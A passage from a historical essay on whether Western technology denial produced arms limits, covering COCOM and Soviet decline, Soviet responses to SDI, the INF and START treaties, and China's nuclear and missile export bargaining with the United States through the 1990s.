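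The story became public in 1987. Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Pentagon officials warned that regaining the ability to track Soviet submarines would cost billions of dollars.

As with the ball-bearing grinders of 1972, the dates give some reason to doubt how much the Toshiba machines mattered. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, so the machines probably helped but did not start the improvement. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow until 1985, had helped the Soviet navy learn how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian police also found that firms in other COCOM countries had sold the Soviet Union comparable machines in the 1970s.

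The scandal broke while the two governments were negotiating over missiles in Europe, but the talks continued. Moscow also remained interested in limits at sea even though its submarines had become quieter. In October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed restricting naval activity in northern waters, but the United States, which was far ahead in naval power, was not interested.

### Why the gap frightened Moscow

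The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make the most careful case that material decline drove the change in Soviet policy. They estimate that defence took about 40 per cent of the Soviet budget and 15–20 per cent of national output in the early 1980s, compared with around 6 per cent of output in the United States. The Soviet growth rate fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, even on CIA figures that probably overstate Soviet growth.

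The gap in electronics was far wider. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many. The comparison is crude, because the Soviet armed forces had priority access to the country's electronics and did not rely on personal computers in combat. But it gives a fair idea of how small an industry Soviet weapons designers could draw on.

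Many Soviet officers still trusted the weapons they had but worried about the next generation of American conventional weapons, which would use microelectronics to find and hit targets. Military writers warned about these weapons in the early 1980s. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan to build up microelectronics with the kind of all-out effort that had produced the Soviet nuclear arsenal. So some senior officers first responded to the gap by proposing that the country make its own microelectronics on a huge scale. That approach had worked in the 1950s, when the economy was growing at its fastest, but by the 1980s the country could no longer afford it.

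Brooks and Wohlforth also explain why isolation hurt more in the 1980s than before. New technology had become so expensive that Western firms were sharing the cost. In information technology and biotechnology, firms formed an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87, according to one study. Almost all such alliances joined companies in North America, Western Europe and Japan. Soviet industry had to make nearly all its components inside its own bloc. Western firms cooperated most in fields such as computers, aerospace and new materials, which also mattered most for weapons.

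On 4 October 1986, a week before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union had to prevent another round of the arms race. He said the country would lose that round "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities", and that Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's. The statement is hard to dismiss as propaganda because he was speaking privately to colleagues who had access to the real figures. But he was also preparing them for concessions, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger of another round.

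Men who disliked much of what Gorbachev did also said the Soviet Union needed arms reductions. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, his defence minister, joined the attempted coup against him in 1991, but said years later that the country had lacked the power to oppose all of NATO and had to keep negotiating reductions. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission overseeing the arms industry, told a meeting on the START treaty that "we need START like we need bread and water", and was ready to accept a two-to-one disadvantage.

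Brooks and Wohlforth find this testimony striking because conservatives who blame Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse have a strong motive to say that the country could have kept competing. But those who served under him also have a motive to say that nobody had a choice. Belousov's remark is better evidence because a Soviet ambassador wrote it down at the time.

### How much of this was COCOM's doing

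Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet officials clearly recognised that only a milder foreign policy would persuade the West to ease its restrictions on trade and technology. If that is right, technology denial helped to produce arms limits directly, because Moscow accepted them partly to gain access. Their evidence for this claim is thinner than for their others. They rely mainly on a 1988 speech by Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, and on what Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in December 1987. According to Shultz's memoirs, Akhromeev said that his country was in trouble, that this was why it had made "such a lopsided deal" on missiles, and that it could not remain isolated.

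Akhromeev was talking to an American whose goodwill he wanted, and by isolation he probably meant much more than an embargo list. The Soviet government had caused much of the isolation itself. Its laws had kept foreign investors out since the 1920s. It did not allow joint ventures with foreign firms until 1987, and the foreign partner could not hold a majority until December 1988. COCOM could obstruct such partnerships only after Moscow had decided that it wanted them.

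Gorbachev wrote that 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science went to the military. Valery Boldin, his chief of staff and later one of the plotters against him, complained that most Soviet electronics went to a defence sector so closed that civilian industry learned little from it. Vladimir Putin, then a KGB officer, recalled that colleagues in industrial espionage grew frustrated because Soviet industry could not use what they stole. These accounts fit Lind and Mastanduno's judgement that the economic system was the larger cause of the lag.

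COCOM's tighter rules in the 1980s may have widened the microelectronics gap slightly, and they gave Western governments restrictions they could later lift. There is no good estimate of how much of the gap the rules caused. Crediting technology denial with the arms treaties of the period depends on the assumption that this part of the gap changed Soviet decisions, which nobody has shown.

### Objections to the economic explanation

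Brooks and Wohlforth report that Gorbachev began by raising military spending, which is the most awkward fact for their argument. His predecessors had held its growth down, but he put an increase into the five-year plan for 1986–90. He also tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and sent more arms to allies in the Third World.

Gorbachev expected faster growth to pay for all this. By 1988 it plainly would not, and the budget deficit had risen from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent. Brooks and Wohlforth date his truly radical proposals from this period. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The Politburo then discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence to answer critics at home. Gorbachev opposed this because people who knew the figure would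 think the cuts absurdly small.

This order of events fits the troop cuts and START better than the intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) treaty, which Gorbachev signed in December 1987, before the worst of the budget crisis. The INF treaty also saved little money, since the Soviet Union had already built and paid for most of the missiles it gave up. Fear of the cost of a future arms race could still have influenced him, as his words to the Politburo suggest, but the budget squeeze cannot have forced him to sign.

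The change of leader is another difficulty. Mark Kramer, a historian of Soviet policy, pointed out that Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 are full of worry about the Soviet Union's relative decline. Yet Brezhnev and his successors Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who each held office only briefly, did nothing like what Gorbachev did. Kramer concluded that ideology mattered more than Wohlforth had allowed. Wohlforth replied in *Ideology and the Cold War* that setting ideology against power was too rough a contrast.

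English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, likewise faults Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes and excluding others, above all the influence of the reformers around Gorbachev known as the "new thinkers". Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had misunderstood their research design. They argue more broadly that if ideas had been decisive, people with different ideas should have reacted differently to Soviet decline, and most conservatives did not.

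Both sides are partly right. The conservatives' acquiescence suggests that economic decline had weakened the case for going on as before, but it does not show that one of them would have signed the same treaties as general secretary. Andropov knew about the decline, yet his negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983.

Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks Brooks and Wohlforth did not take the economic explanation far enough. He says both American specialists and Soviet leaders had recognised the economic problem since the late 1960s. He bases this on a companion study, later published as *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018). On CIA figures, Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of the American level in 1970. If economic weakness makes a state cautious, Soviet policy should have become more moderate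 well before Gorbachev, and Trachtenberg argues that it did.

Trachtenberg's best example is Poland. In December 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening communist rule there, and Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took power. One of his reasons was that the West would respond with heavy economic and political sanctions. Trachtenberg also cites CIA analysts who reported in 1976 that Moscow was holding back communist parties in Western Europe, partly because their success might threaten its access to Western technology. Kramer, who published the Polish documents in English, regarded Andropov's remark as an anomaly, though Trachtenberg is surely right that nobody at the meeting contradicted Andropov.

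If Trachtenberg's dates are correct, Soviet caution began while the embargo was loosening, which strengthens the economic explanation and weakens the case for technology denial. In his examples, Moscow held back because it feared losing trade it already had, and suppliers could not threaten to cut off goods they had already refused to sell. The examples also concern Poland and the communist parties of Western Europe, and a government can be cautious abroad while still building missiles, as Brezhnev's did.

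Trachtenberg also asks, but does not answer, why a weak economy should have forced the Soviet Union to make concessions when it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Even if the Americans built something much more advanced, Soviet engineers might have found an affordable way to counter it. Reagan's missile-defence programme is the best case for examining this question.

### What Soviet planners made of Star Wars

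On 23 March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them in space, that might one day shoot down Soviet missiles. Critics called it Star Wars. It depended on sensors and computing, where the Soviet Union was furthest behind. In a popular version of how the Cold War ended, Soviet leaders saw that they could not afford this race and gave up. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

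In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tests that story against Soviet records, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev kept copies of official decisions and his own notes of meetings. Most of the papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, were written at the time, unlike memoirs.

Podvig finds that SDI hardly figured in Soviet planning for the first year or more. An official commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical, having given up on their own missile-defence laser in 1978 after years of work. Some historians credit SDI with bringing Moscow back to the talks it had left in 1983, but Podvig points out that the Soviet side returned with essentially the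 same positions and that Washington gave way by agreeing to discuss space weapons.

The Soviet defence industry, however, saw an opportunity. In July 1985 it won approval for two large programmes, one for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Most of the projects were older ones relabelled, and few got beyond paper research, so Podvig doubts that they put any measurable strain on the economy. But at this stage SDI had given Soviet arms makers a better argument for new weapons and had not advanced arms limits.

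On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence without copying it, and it had detailed plans by the following summer. Soviet missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, leaving less time to hit them during launch, and could spin so that a laser would not heat one spot for long. They could also carry more decoys, while rockets launched from the ground attacked the American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology. Soviet planners estimated that the anti-satellite package would cost about 5 per cent as much as their programme for ground-based defences, and less than 1 per cent as much as the space programme.

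Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their missiles. Until then, Soviet planners had believed they could not safely do so while the United States was free to build a missile defence under SDI, because a smaller force is easier to stop. They therefore insisted on limiting defences first and were prepared to wait. They also wanted limits because they doubted they could restrain their own defence industry if the Americans went ahead.

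The Kataev papers come from staff who dealt with the arms industry, so they are a better guide to weapons programmes than to Gorbachev's fears. Podvig also finds no sign that the leadership considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, which is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's offer at Reykjavik. Even so, the countermeasures seriously weaken the argument that the electronics gap left Moscow no choice. In nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could defeat American technology without matching it. The same was not true of conventional weapons, which were what had worried the generals.

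### From Reykjavik to the two treaties

At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and to remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return he wanted the United States to confine its work on SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the whole package.

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whatever happened to SDI. That month Soviet officials also removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests from Skif-DM, a 1985 project for a spacecraft linked to a future anti-satellite laser. The Politburo approved the May launch only at the last moment, and the craft failed to reach orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback.

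Several things had changed since October, but COCOM's rules had not. Work on the countermeasures was under way. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile in December, argued at a Moscow conference in February that SDI would never work well and should not hold up a treaty. His advice supports English's emphasis on ideas, though nobody can say how much influence it had.

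In November 1981 Reagan offered not to deploy American intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Brezhnev's government refused. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted much the same bargain and agreed to include shorter-range missiles as well. COCOM's controls were tight in both years, so they cannot by themselves explain the change.

The American missiles can account for part of the change in the Soviet position. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Moscow took them seriously enough to try to adapt the capital's missile defences to stop them. In 1981 the Soviet Union would have been giving up real missiles in exchange for planned ones, but by 1987 it could trade them for the removal of missiles already aimed at it.

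Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Soviet officers most resented Gorbachev's decision to give up the Oka, a new missile which they said could fly only 400 kilometres and so fell outside the treaty.

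Gorbachev also let American inspectors live outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for up to thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In 1970 Moscow had rejected any inspection on its territory to check a ban on MIRVs. For a state that relied partly on smuggled technology, admitting inspectors was a bigger concession than the number of missiles suggests.

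The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took longer. In September 1989 Shevardnadze told the Americans that Moscow would sign it without an agreement on missile defence. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the treaty on 31 July 1991.

| | INF treaty, 1987 | START, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads |
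| Soviet reduction | 1,846 missiles destroyed | From 10,271 warheads to 6,000 |
| American reduction | 846 missiles destroyed | From 10,563 warheads to 6,000 |
| Deadline met | 1991 | 2001 |

The START warhead figures follow the treaty's counting rules, which favoured the United States because they counted a bomber loaded with many ordinary nuclear bombs as carrying one warhead. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of 308 SS-18s, the heavy missiles that had worried Washington since the 1970s. By the time it signed, its economy was collapsing and the Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern Europe, had dissolved. START therefore fits Brooks and Wohlforth's account much better than the INF treaty does. It is weaker evidence about the effects of technology denial, because by 1991 Moscow could hardly afford its existing forces, whatever technology it could buy abroad.

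### How COCOM ended

Moscow received very little Western technology in return for the INF treaty. COCOM's members kept the "no exceptions" rule for more than a year after the signing, and dropped it in 1989 after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The larger change came in June 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. The members removed 30 of the 116 categories on the industrial list at once and agreed to replace the rest with a shorter "core list", which took effect in September 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Soviet leaders began their retreat without firm guarantees of Western technology or capital. Soviet leaders may still have hoped that concessions would loosen the embargo.

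After the Soviet Union dissolved, COCOM's members were giving Russia aid while their export control list still treated it as an adversary. In November 1992 they invited the former Soviet republics to a forum on export controls. They closed COCOM on 31 March 1994 but kept their national controls while they negotiated a successor. Russia took part in those negotiations, and in 1996 it became one of the 33 founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods.

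Under Wassenaar's rules, governments agree on common lists of controlled goods and technologies and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each decides on its own exports and none can veto another's. Russia therefore got a say in what the lists contained in return for its export pledge on Iran, but Western governments could still refuse to sell it anything on them.

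## China and nuclear limits, 1959–1998: from the Soviet cutoff to the test ban treaty

While COCOM's members were withholding technology from the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders promised in 1957 to help China build a nuclear bomb. They broke the promise in 1959 and had called all their nuclear experts home by August 1960. China then stayed out of the main nuclear treaties for about thirty years. The cutoff was not necessarily the reason, since China already wanted its own bomb and distrusted both superpowers.

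### Moscow's promise and refusal

Shen and Xia, historians who worked from Chinese and Russian archives, find that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first agreed to give China nuclear help in 1954 because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle in Moscow. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* reports that in the spring of 1957 he decided to give China bomb technology, help it set up a nuclear centre near Beijing and send scientists to teach Chinese specialists how to make a weapon. Soviet atomic scientists arrived that May.

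In return, Moscow soon wanted China to support a halt to nuclear tests. Khrushchev (1958) urged Premier Zhou Enlai to do so in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*. China had no bomb, so a lasting halt would have kept it from ever testing one.

In the autumn of 1958 China shelled islands held by Taiwan and brought on a crisis with the United States. Shen and Xia think this unnerved the Soviet leaders and led Khrushchev to withdraw his promise of a sample bomb. The Soviet leaders gave their official reason in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June. They wrote that handing over a bomb and its technical data could harm the socialist countries' efforts in the test ban talks with the West at Geneva. They promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out.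 Both reasons may have been genuine, but the one they gave Beijing in writing put a test ban with the West ahead of a Chinese bomb.

### The "nuclear monopoly"

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. All three had already tested extensively in the atmosphere. China conducted its first test, also in the atmosphere, fourteen months after the signing.

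Chinese leaders called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a conspiracy to preserve a nuclear monopoly. They also accused Moscow of letting the communist side fall behind by sharing no technical information since 1959, according to The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China's 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up*. They proposed instead a complete ban on tests and the destruction of all nuclear weapons. Gromyko had made a similar offer in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Nichols (1999), in *Understanding China's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy*, points out that China stopped supporting a complete test ban after its own first test, because a ban would have halted its programme. China's proposal is therefore weak evidence that it was willing to accept arms limits.

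China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a nuclear warhead on a guided missile two years later, and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Shen writes in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the end of Soviet aid was a significant setback but came far too late to stop the programme, because the aid had already helped China build a nuclear industry.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and required all other members to forgo them. China could have joined as a nuclear power without giving up any warheads, but the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion of the United States and the Soviet Union".

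### What the cutoff explains

The fullest study of China's turn towards international nuclear rules is Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials and ten months in Beijing. Medeiros dates Mao's decision to build a bomb to the mid-1950s, when Soviet help was only beginning. Mao wanted the bomb to deter both superpowers. By one historian's count, the United States threatened China with nuclear weapons seven times in the 1950s.

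China's hostility to nuclear limits also predated the cutoff. According to Nichols, the commander of its air force said in 1958 that nuclear weapons should spread to as many countries as possible because this would improve the chances of disarmament. France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, also rejected the 1963 treaty and stayed out of the NPT until 1992, although Moscow had never promised it anything. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had refused to share its bomb secrets with France, but it suggests that any latecomer had reason to resist rules written by the states ahead of it.

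The Soviet cutoff probably delayed the Chinese bomb and made Beijing's attacks on Moscow angrier. It also pushed China into self-supply earlier than its leaders had planned. But it does not explain well why China originally refused the treaties.

China became more cautious about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons once it had its own. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make them, and Beijing reportedly turned down Egypt and then Libya. By the early 1970s, its leaders worried that Japan might build nuclear weapons. Pakistan was the main exception. Medeiros concludes that China probably agreed in 1976 to help its bomb programme, and American intelligence indicates that China later supplied a basic design and some highly enriched uranium.

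### The first half of the reactor bargain, 1981–1985

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, and China soon wanted American nuclear reactors. It was short of electricity and planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Most other countries' designs derived from American ones, and only American firms had transferred complete reactor plans abroad. US law forbade reactor exports without a nuclear cooperation agreement, and Washington would not sign one while China sold nuclear materials without safeguards. China had sold uranium or heavy water without safeguards to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and its rival India. Medeiros thinks most of these sales were for profit.

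Talks between China and the United States on nuclear cooperation began in the autumn of 1981 and broke down in 1982 because China would not accept safeguards on its exports. They resumed in July 1983. That October the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to admit China, which became a member on 1 January 1984. China promised to export nuclear items only for peaceful purposes, to require safeguards on all of them, and to bar buyers from reselling them without its consent. Days later Premier Zhao Ziyang declared in a toast at the White House that China did not encourage nuclear proliferation or help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. Negotiators initialled the agreement in April, during President Reagan's visit to Beijing.

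Two months later the American press reported that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, and that China might have given Pakistan a bomb design. The administration put the agreement on hold and asked for firmer promises. Chinese officials mostly repeated their earlier promise to new audiences, though in January 1985 Vice-Premier Li Peng said explicitly that it also applied to the future. That spring Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, presented a written summary of what Washington believed China had promised, reportedly including an end to help for Pakistan's bomb. The Chinese would not sign it, but Kennedy testified that they had agreed to it orally.

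The two governments signed the agreement in July 1985. Congress approved it in December on condition that the president first certify China's good conduct, which Reagan was unwilling to do. The United States kept withholding reactors for more than twelve years.

The bargaining had nonetheless changed Chinese practice. In agreements with Brazil and Argentina in 1984 and 1985, China required the safeguards it had refused to accept from Washington in 1982. But China's nuclear ties with Pakistan continued, and the Reagan administration did not press hard because it needed both countries' help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. China still refused to join the NPT. Medeiros suggests that Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, did not want such an open break with Mao's policies while he was pushing through controversial economic reforms.

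### Why China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Around 1987, Chinese officials began debating whether to join the Nonproliferation Treaty. Several told Medeiros they had noticed that it was odd for China to condemn a treaty whose main export rules it had already accepted, and that China would lose nothing by joining.

The superpowers' own arms limits weakened the old objection that the treaty restricted other countries while the superpowers built up their arsenals. The INF agreement and progress towards START mattered especially to the Chinese military. Moscow's acceptance of limits, whatever its cause, therefore made China more willing to join the treaty. Many developing countries had also joined during the 1980s, which made it harder for China to oppose the treaty on their behalf.

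Events between 1989 and 1991 determined when China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Western governments and Japan shunned Beijing, and its leaders looked for ways to repair relations. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside it. China announced its own decision that August, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. Japan provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it. China joined in March 1992.

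American technology played a smaller part in China's decision to join the NPT. Membership was a condition for activating the 1985 agreement, which won over China's nuclear industry. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan 2002) attributes the decision mainly to concern for China's image, which had suffered from reports of a reactor it was building in Algeria. Because China already had its arsenal, membership required it to give up little, but that had been true since 1968. China's wish to recover its standing after 1989 explains the timing much better.

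### Threats over exports, 1991–1996

Washington relied more on threats in these years and achieved less with them. In 1991 American satellites spotted a reactor that China was building in Algeria, which was not under safeguards. Chinese diplomats replied that they had signed the contract in February 1983, before China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency and accepted its rules, but Algeria soon agreed to inspections. American officials were partly to blame for American suspicions of a secret plot, because China had given Ambassador Richard Kennedy's office a copy of the contract in 1988 and the office had failed to pass it on.

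China also made concessions on Iran, but only when the timing suited it. In 1992 it dropped the sale of a 20-megawatt research reactor shortly before Congress voted on whether to attach conditions to China's normal trade status. In 1995 it suspended a sale of two power reactors. It rejected the American demand to end all nuclear trade with Iran, arguing correctly that the NPT allowed such trade under safeguards.

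The most serious dispute concerned 5,000 ring magnets, parts for enrichment centrifuges, which a Chinese state company had sold to Pakistan's Kahuta plant. US law could have forced the president to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for American firms doing business in China. Chinese diplomats never admitted the sale, and privately said they had not known of it. On 11 May 1996 China publicly pledged not to assist any nuclear facility without safeguards, and the United States imposed no sanctions. That September, the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* noted that China still belonged to no multilateral supplier group.

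### The second half of the bargain, 1996–1998

The May 1996 pledge revived the 1985 agreement. The Clinton administration set four conditions for activating it, and Medeiros describes what China conceded on each.

| American condition | What China did |
|---|---|
| End help to Pakistan's unsafeguarded plants and bomb programme | Repeated the 1996 pledge and banned exchanges of nuclear weapons information |
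| Join a multilateral export control group | Joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 |
| Control nuclear exports by law | Published rules in September 1997 with licences, penalties and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own list |
| Curtail nuclear trade with Iran | Promised in writing in October 1997 to start no new projects and cancelled the largest ones |

The Zangger Committee is an older group of suppliers that agrees on which exports require safeguards under the NPT. China's promise on Iran was the hardest to obtain. China gave up the suspended sale of two power reactors to Iran and a plant for converting uranium into the form that centrifuges use, keeping only two small projects that Washington considered harmless. The NPT did not require any of this. Clinton then made the certification that Reagan had refused, and the agreement took effect in March 1998.

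By then China hardly needed American reactors. It had bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia, was having trouble fitting the different designs together, and had cut back its plans for nuclear power. Some Chinese experts feared that American firms would use the country to test unproven designs. Four years after the agreement took effect, Chinese companies had not bought a single American reactor.

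Chinese Foreign Ministry officials told Medeiros that their leaders had made the concessions for political reasons. President Jiang Zemin wanted a successful summit in Washington in October 1997, the first state visit by a Chinese leader since 1985, and the agreement was one of the few substantial results the two governments could announce. Several people in the military and the defence industry thought he had given up trade with Iran and got nothing in return. China made its largest concession when the withheld technology was worth least to it. The agreement had become valuable as a sign of good relations, and Washington might have obtained much the same concessions by offering something else of equal prestige.

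A country may break a promise it made for the sake of good relations if those relations worsen. According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official implied late in 1997 that China could resume nuclear exports to Iran. But early in 1998, when American intelligence discovered that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used in uranium conversion, Beijing stopped the deal. In its reports up to 2001, the CIA found that China was keeping its promise.

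Nichols's judgement that American pressure worked when it matched China's priorities fits this record better than Medeiros's conclusion that American policy was instrumental in these changes. Medeiros relies heavily on diplomats, who have an obvious reason to credit diplomacy, and even his own evidence suggests the narrower conclusion. Washington wanted an end to help for Pakistan's bomb in both 1985 and 1997, and offered the same agreement each time. In 1985 it got only an unsigned summary. It got published rules in 1997, after China had joined the NPT, trained its own specialists and decided that it wanted a better relationship.

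### Limits on China's own weapons

Nearly everything China conceded to Washington was an export pledge, including its missile promises of the 1990s, which it kept less reliably. Its treaty commitments were more mixed.

| Commitment | Limit on China's own weapons | Limit on its exports |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy agency, 1984 | None | Safeguards on nuclear sales |
| NPT, 1992 | A general promise to work towards disarmament | No help with other states' bombs |
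| Test ban treaty, signed 1996 | No nuclear test explosions | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified 1997 | No chemical weapons, with inspections | No transfers of chemical weapons |
| Zangger Committee and Iran pledge, 1997 | None | Agreed control list, no new nuclear projects in Iran |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004 | None | New sales only to states with their whole programme under safeguards |

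China's long wait before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group fits this reading. The group's rules would have barred China from selling new reactors to Pakistan, because Pakistan kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the strongest evidence that China became willing to limit its own arms. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons. Negotiations lasted from January 1994 to August 1996. Chinese weapons scientists and much of the military argued that China was "not technically ready". The United States could maintain its warheads without testing, and the scientists feared that American missile defences might one day stop a small Chinese force from retaliating.

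China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate, and two of the tests fell outside its normal season. At the test ban talks, it asked for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and raised objections about inspections, which gave its scientists more time. In June 1996 it announced that it would carry out one more test, and soon dropped its main objections. It signed the treaty in September. Chinese leaders had said from the start that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, so they had probably decided by 1993 to sign and to let the scientists finish what they could before the deadline.

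It is uncertain how complete the arsenal was by then. In 1999 the Chinese government announced that it had mastered the neutron bomb and small warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. It was responding to an American congressional report that accused China of stealing warhead designs, so it had a motive to exaggerate its achievements. The hurried testing suggests that the scientists still had work to do in 1994, though they may have finished the most important part by 1996.

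Foreign pressure also influenced China's decision. After France finished its last tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grants to China over the tests, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, had protested. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's reputation as a responsible power was at stake and that a test ban would help limit other countries' weapons, and the leadership sided with it against the military. Nobody offered China reactors or any other withheld technology in exchange for signing the treaty.

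China signed the test ban treaty after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. The Soviet Union had waited for rough equality in launchers before negotiating, but China seems to have needed only enough confidence that its small force could retaliate. China did not ratify the treaty, however, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

China accepted no limit on the number of its warheads. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988, when the two countries were negotiating cuts close to that size, it asked for "drastic" reductions first.

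## China and Russia under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987–2004

By 1998 China had accepted most of the international rules on nuclear exports. It conceded much less on missiles, although the United States pressed it for just as long. The seven governments that founded the MTCR in 1987 wanted to keep missile technology from China and the Soviet bloc, among others. But China was selling missiles itself, and Moscow soon agreed to sell rocket engines to India.

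A 1990 American law requires the president to punish foreign companies that sell items on the regime's list to states outside it, mainly by cutting them off from American technology. For China, the most valuable items at stake were American-built satellites, because Chinese state companies earned foreign currency by launching satellites for other countries.

In these bargains, the United States wanted export pledges from China. It never offered to relax its controls if China cut its own missiles, so the bargains are only indirect evidence about arms limits. They are a better test of whether withholding technology can produce restraint of any kind.

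### How missiles became a Chinese export

In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping cut weapons orders and told arms factories to support themselves. Medeiros traces China's missile trade to that decision. In April 1984 a state missile institute began developing an export-only missile with a 600-kilometre range. It was named the M-9, with the M taken from the English word "missile". Another unit developed the shorter-range M-11. Poly Technologies, a trading company run by the army's General Staff, sold old weapons from army stocks.

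China's largest sale came to light in March 1988, when American officials learned that it had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. The deal earned China close to $3 billion, nearly a quarter of its published defence budget that year. The Saudis had turned to Beijing after the US Congress refused to sell them fighters and short-range missiles.

China had sold Iran Silkworm anti-ship missiles, and in October 1987 one of them hit a tanker sailing under the American flag in the Persian Gulf. President Reagan responded by suspending a plan to loosen controls on high-technology exports to China. The Chinese foreign minister denied the sales even when an American official showed him satellite photographs. In March 1988 the minister publicly promised "strict measures" to keep such missiles from reaching Iran, and the United States lifted the suspension.

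That September the American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, went to Beijing to seek a promise of restraint in selling missiles like the DF-3. Deng offered restraint in general terms. Carlucci told him that the United States would let Chinese rockets carry American satellites, at $15 million to $30 million a launch, in the hope that launch fees would replace income from missile sales. He came home "fully satisfied", but he had not asked what China counted as an intermediate-range missile. Chinese companies were already offering the M-9 to Syria and the M-11 to Pakistan.

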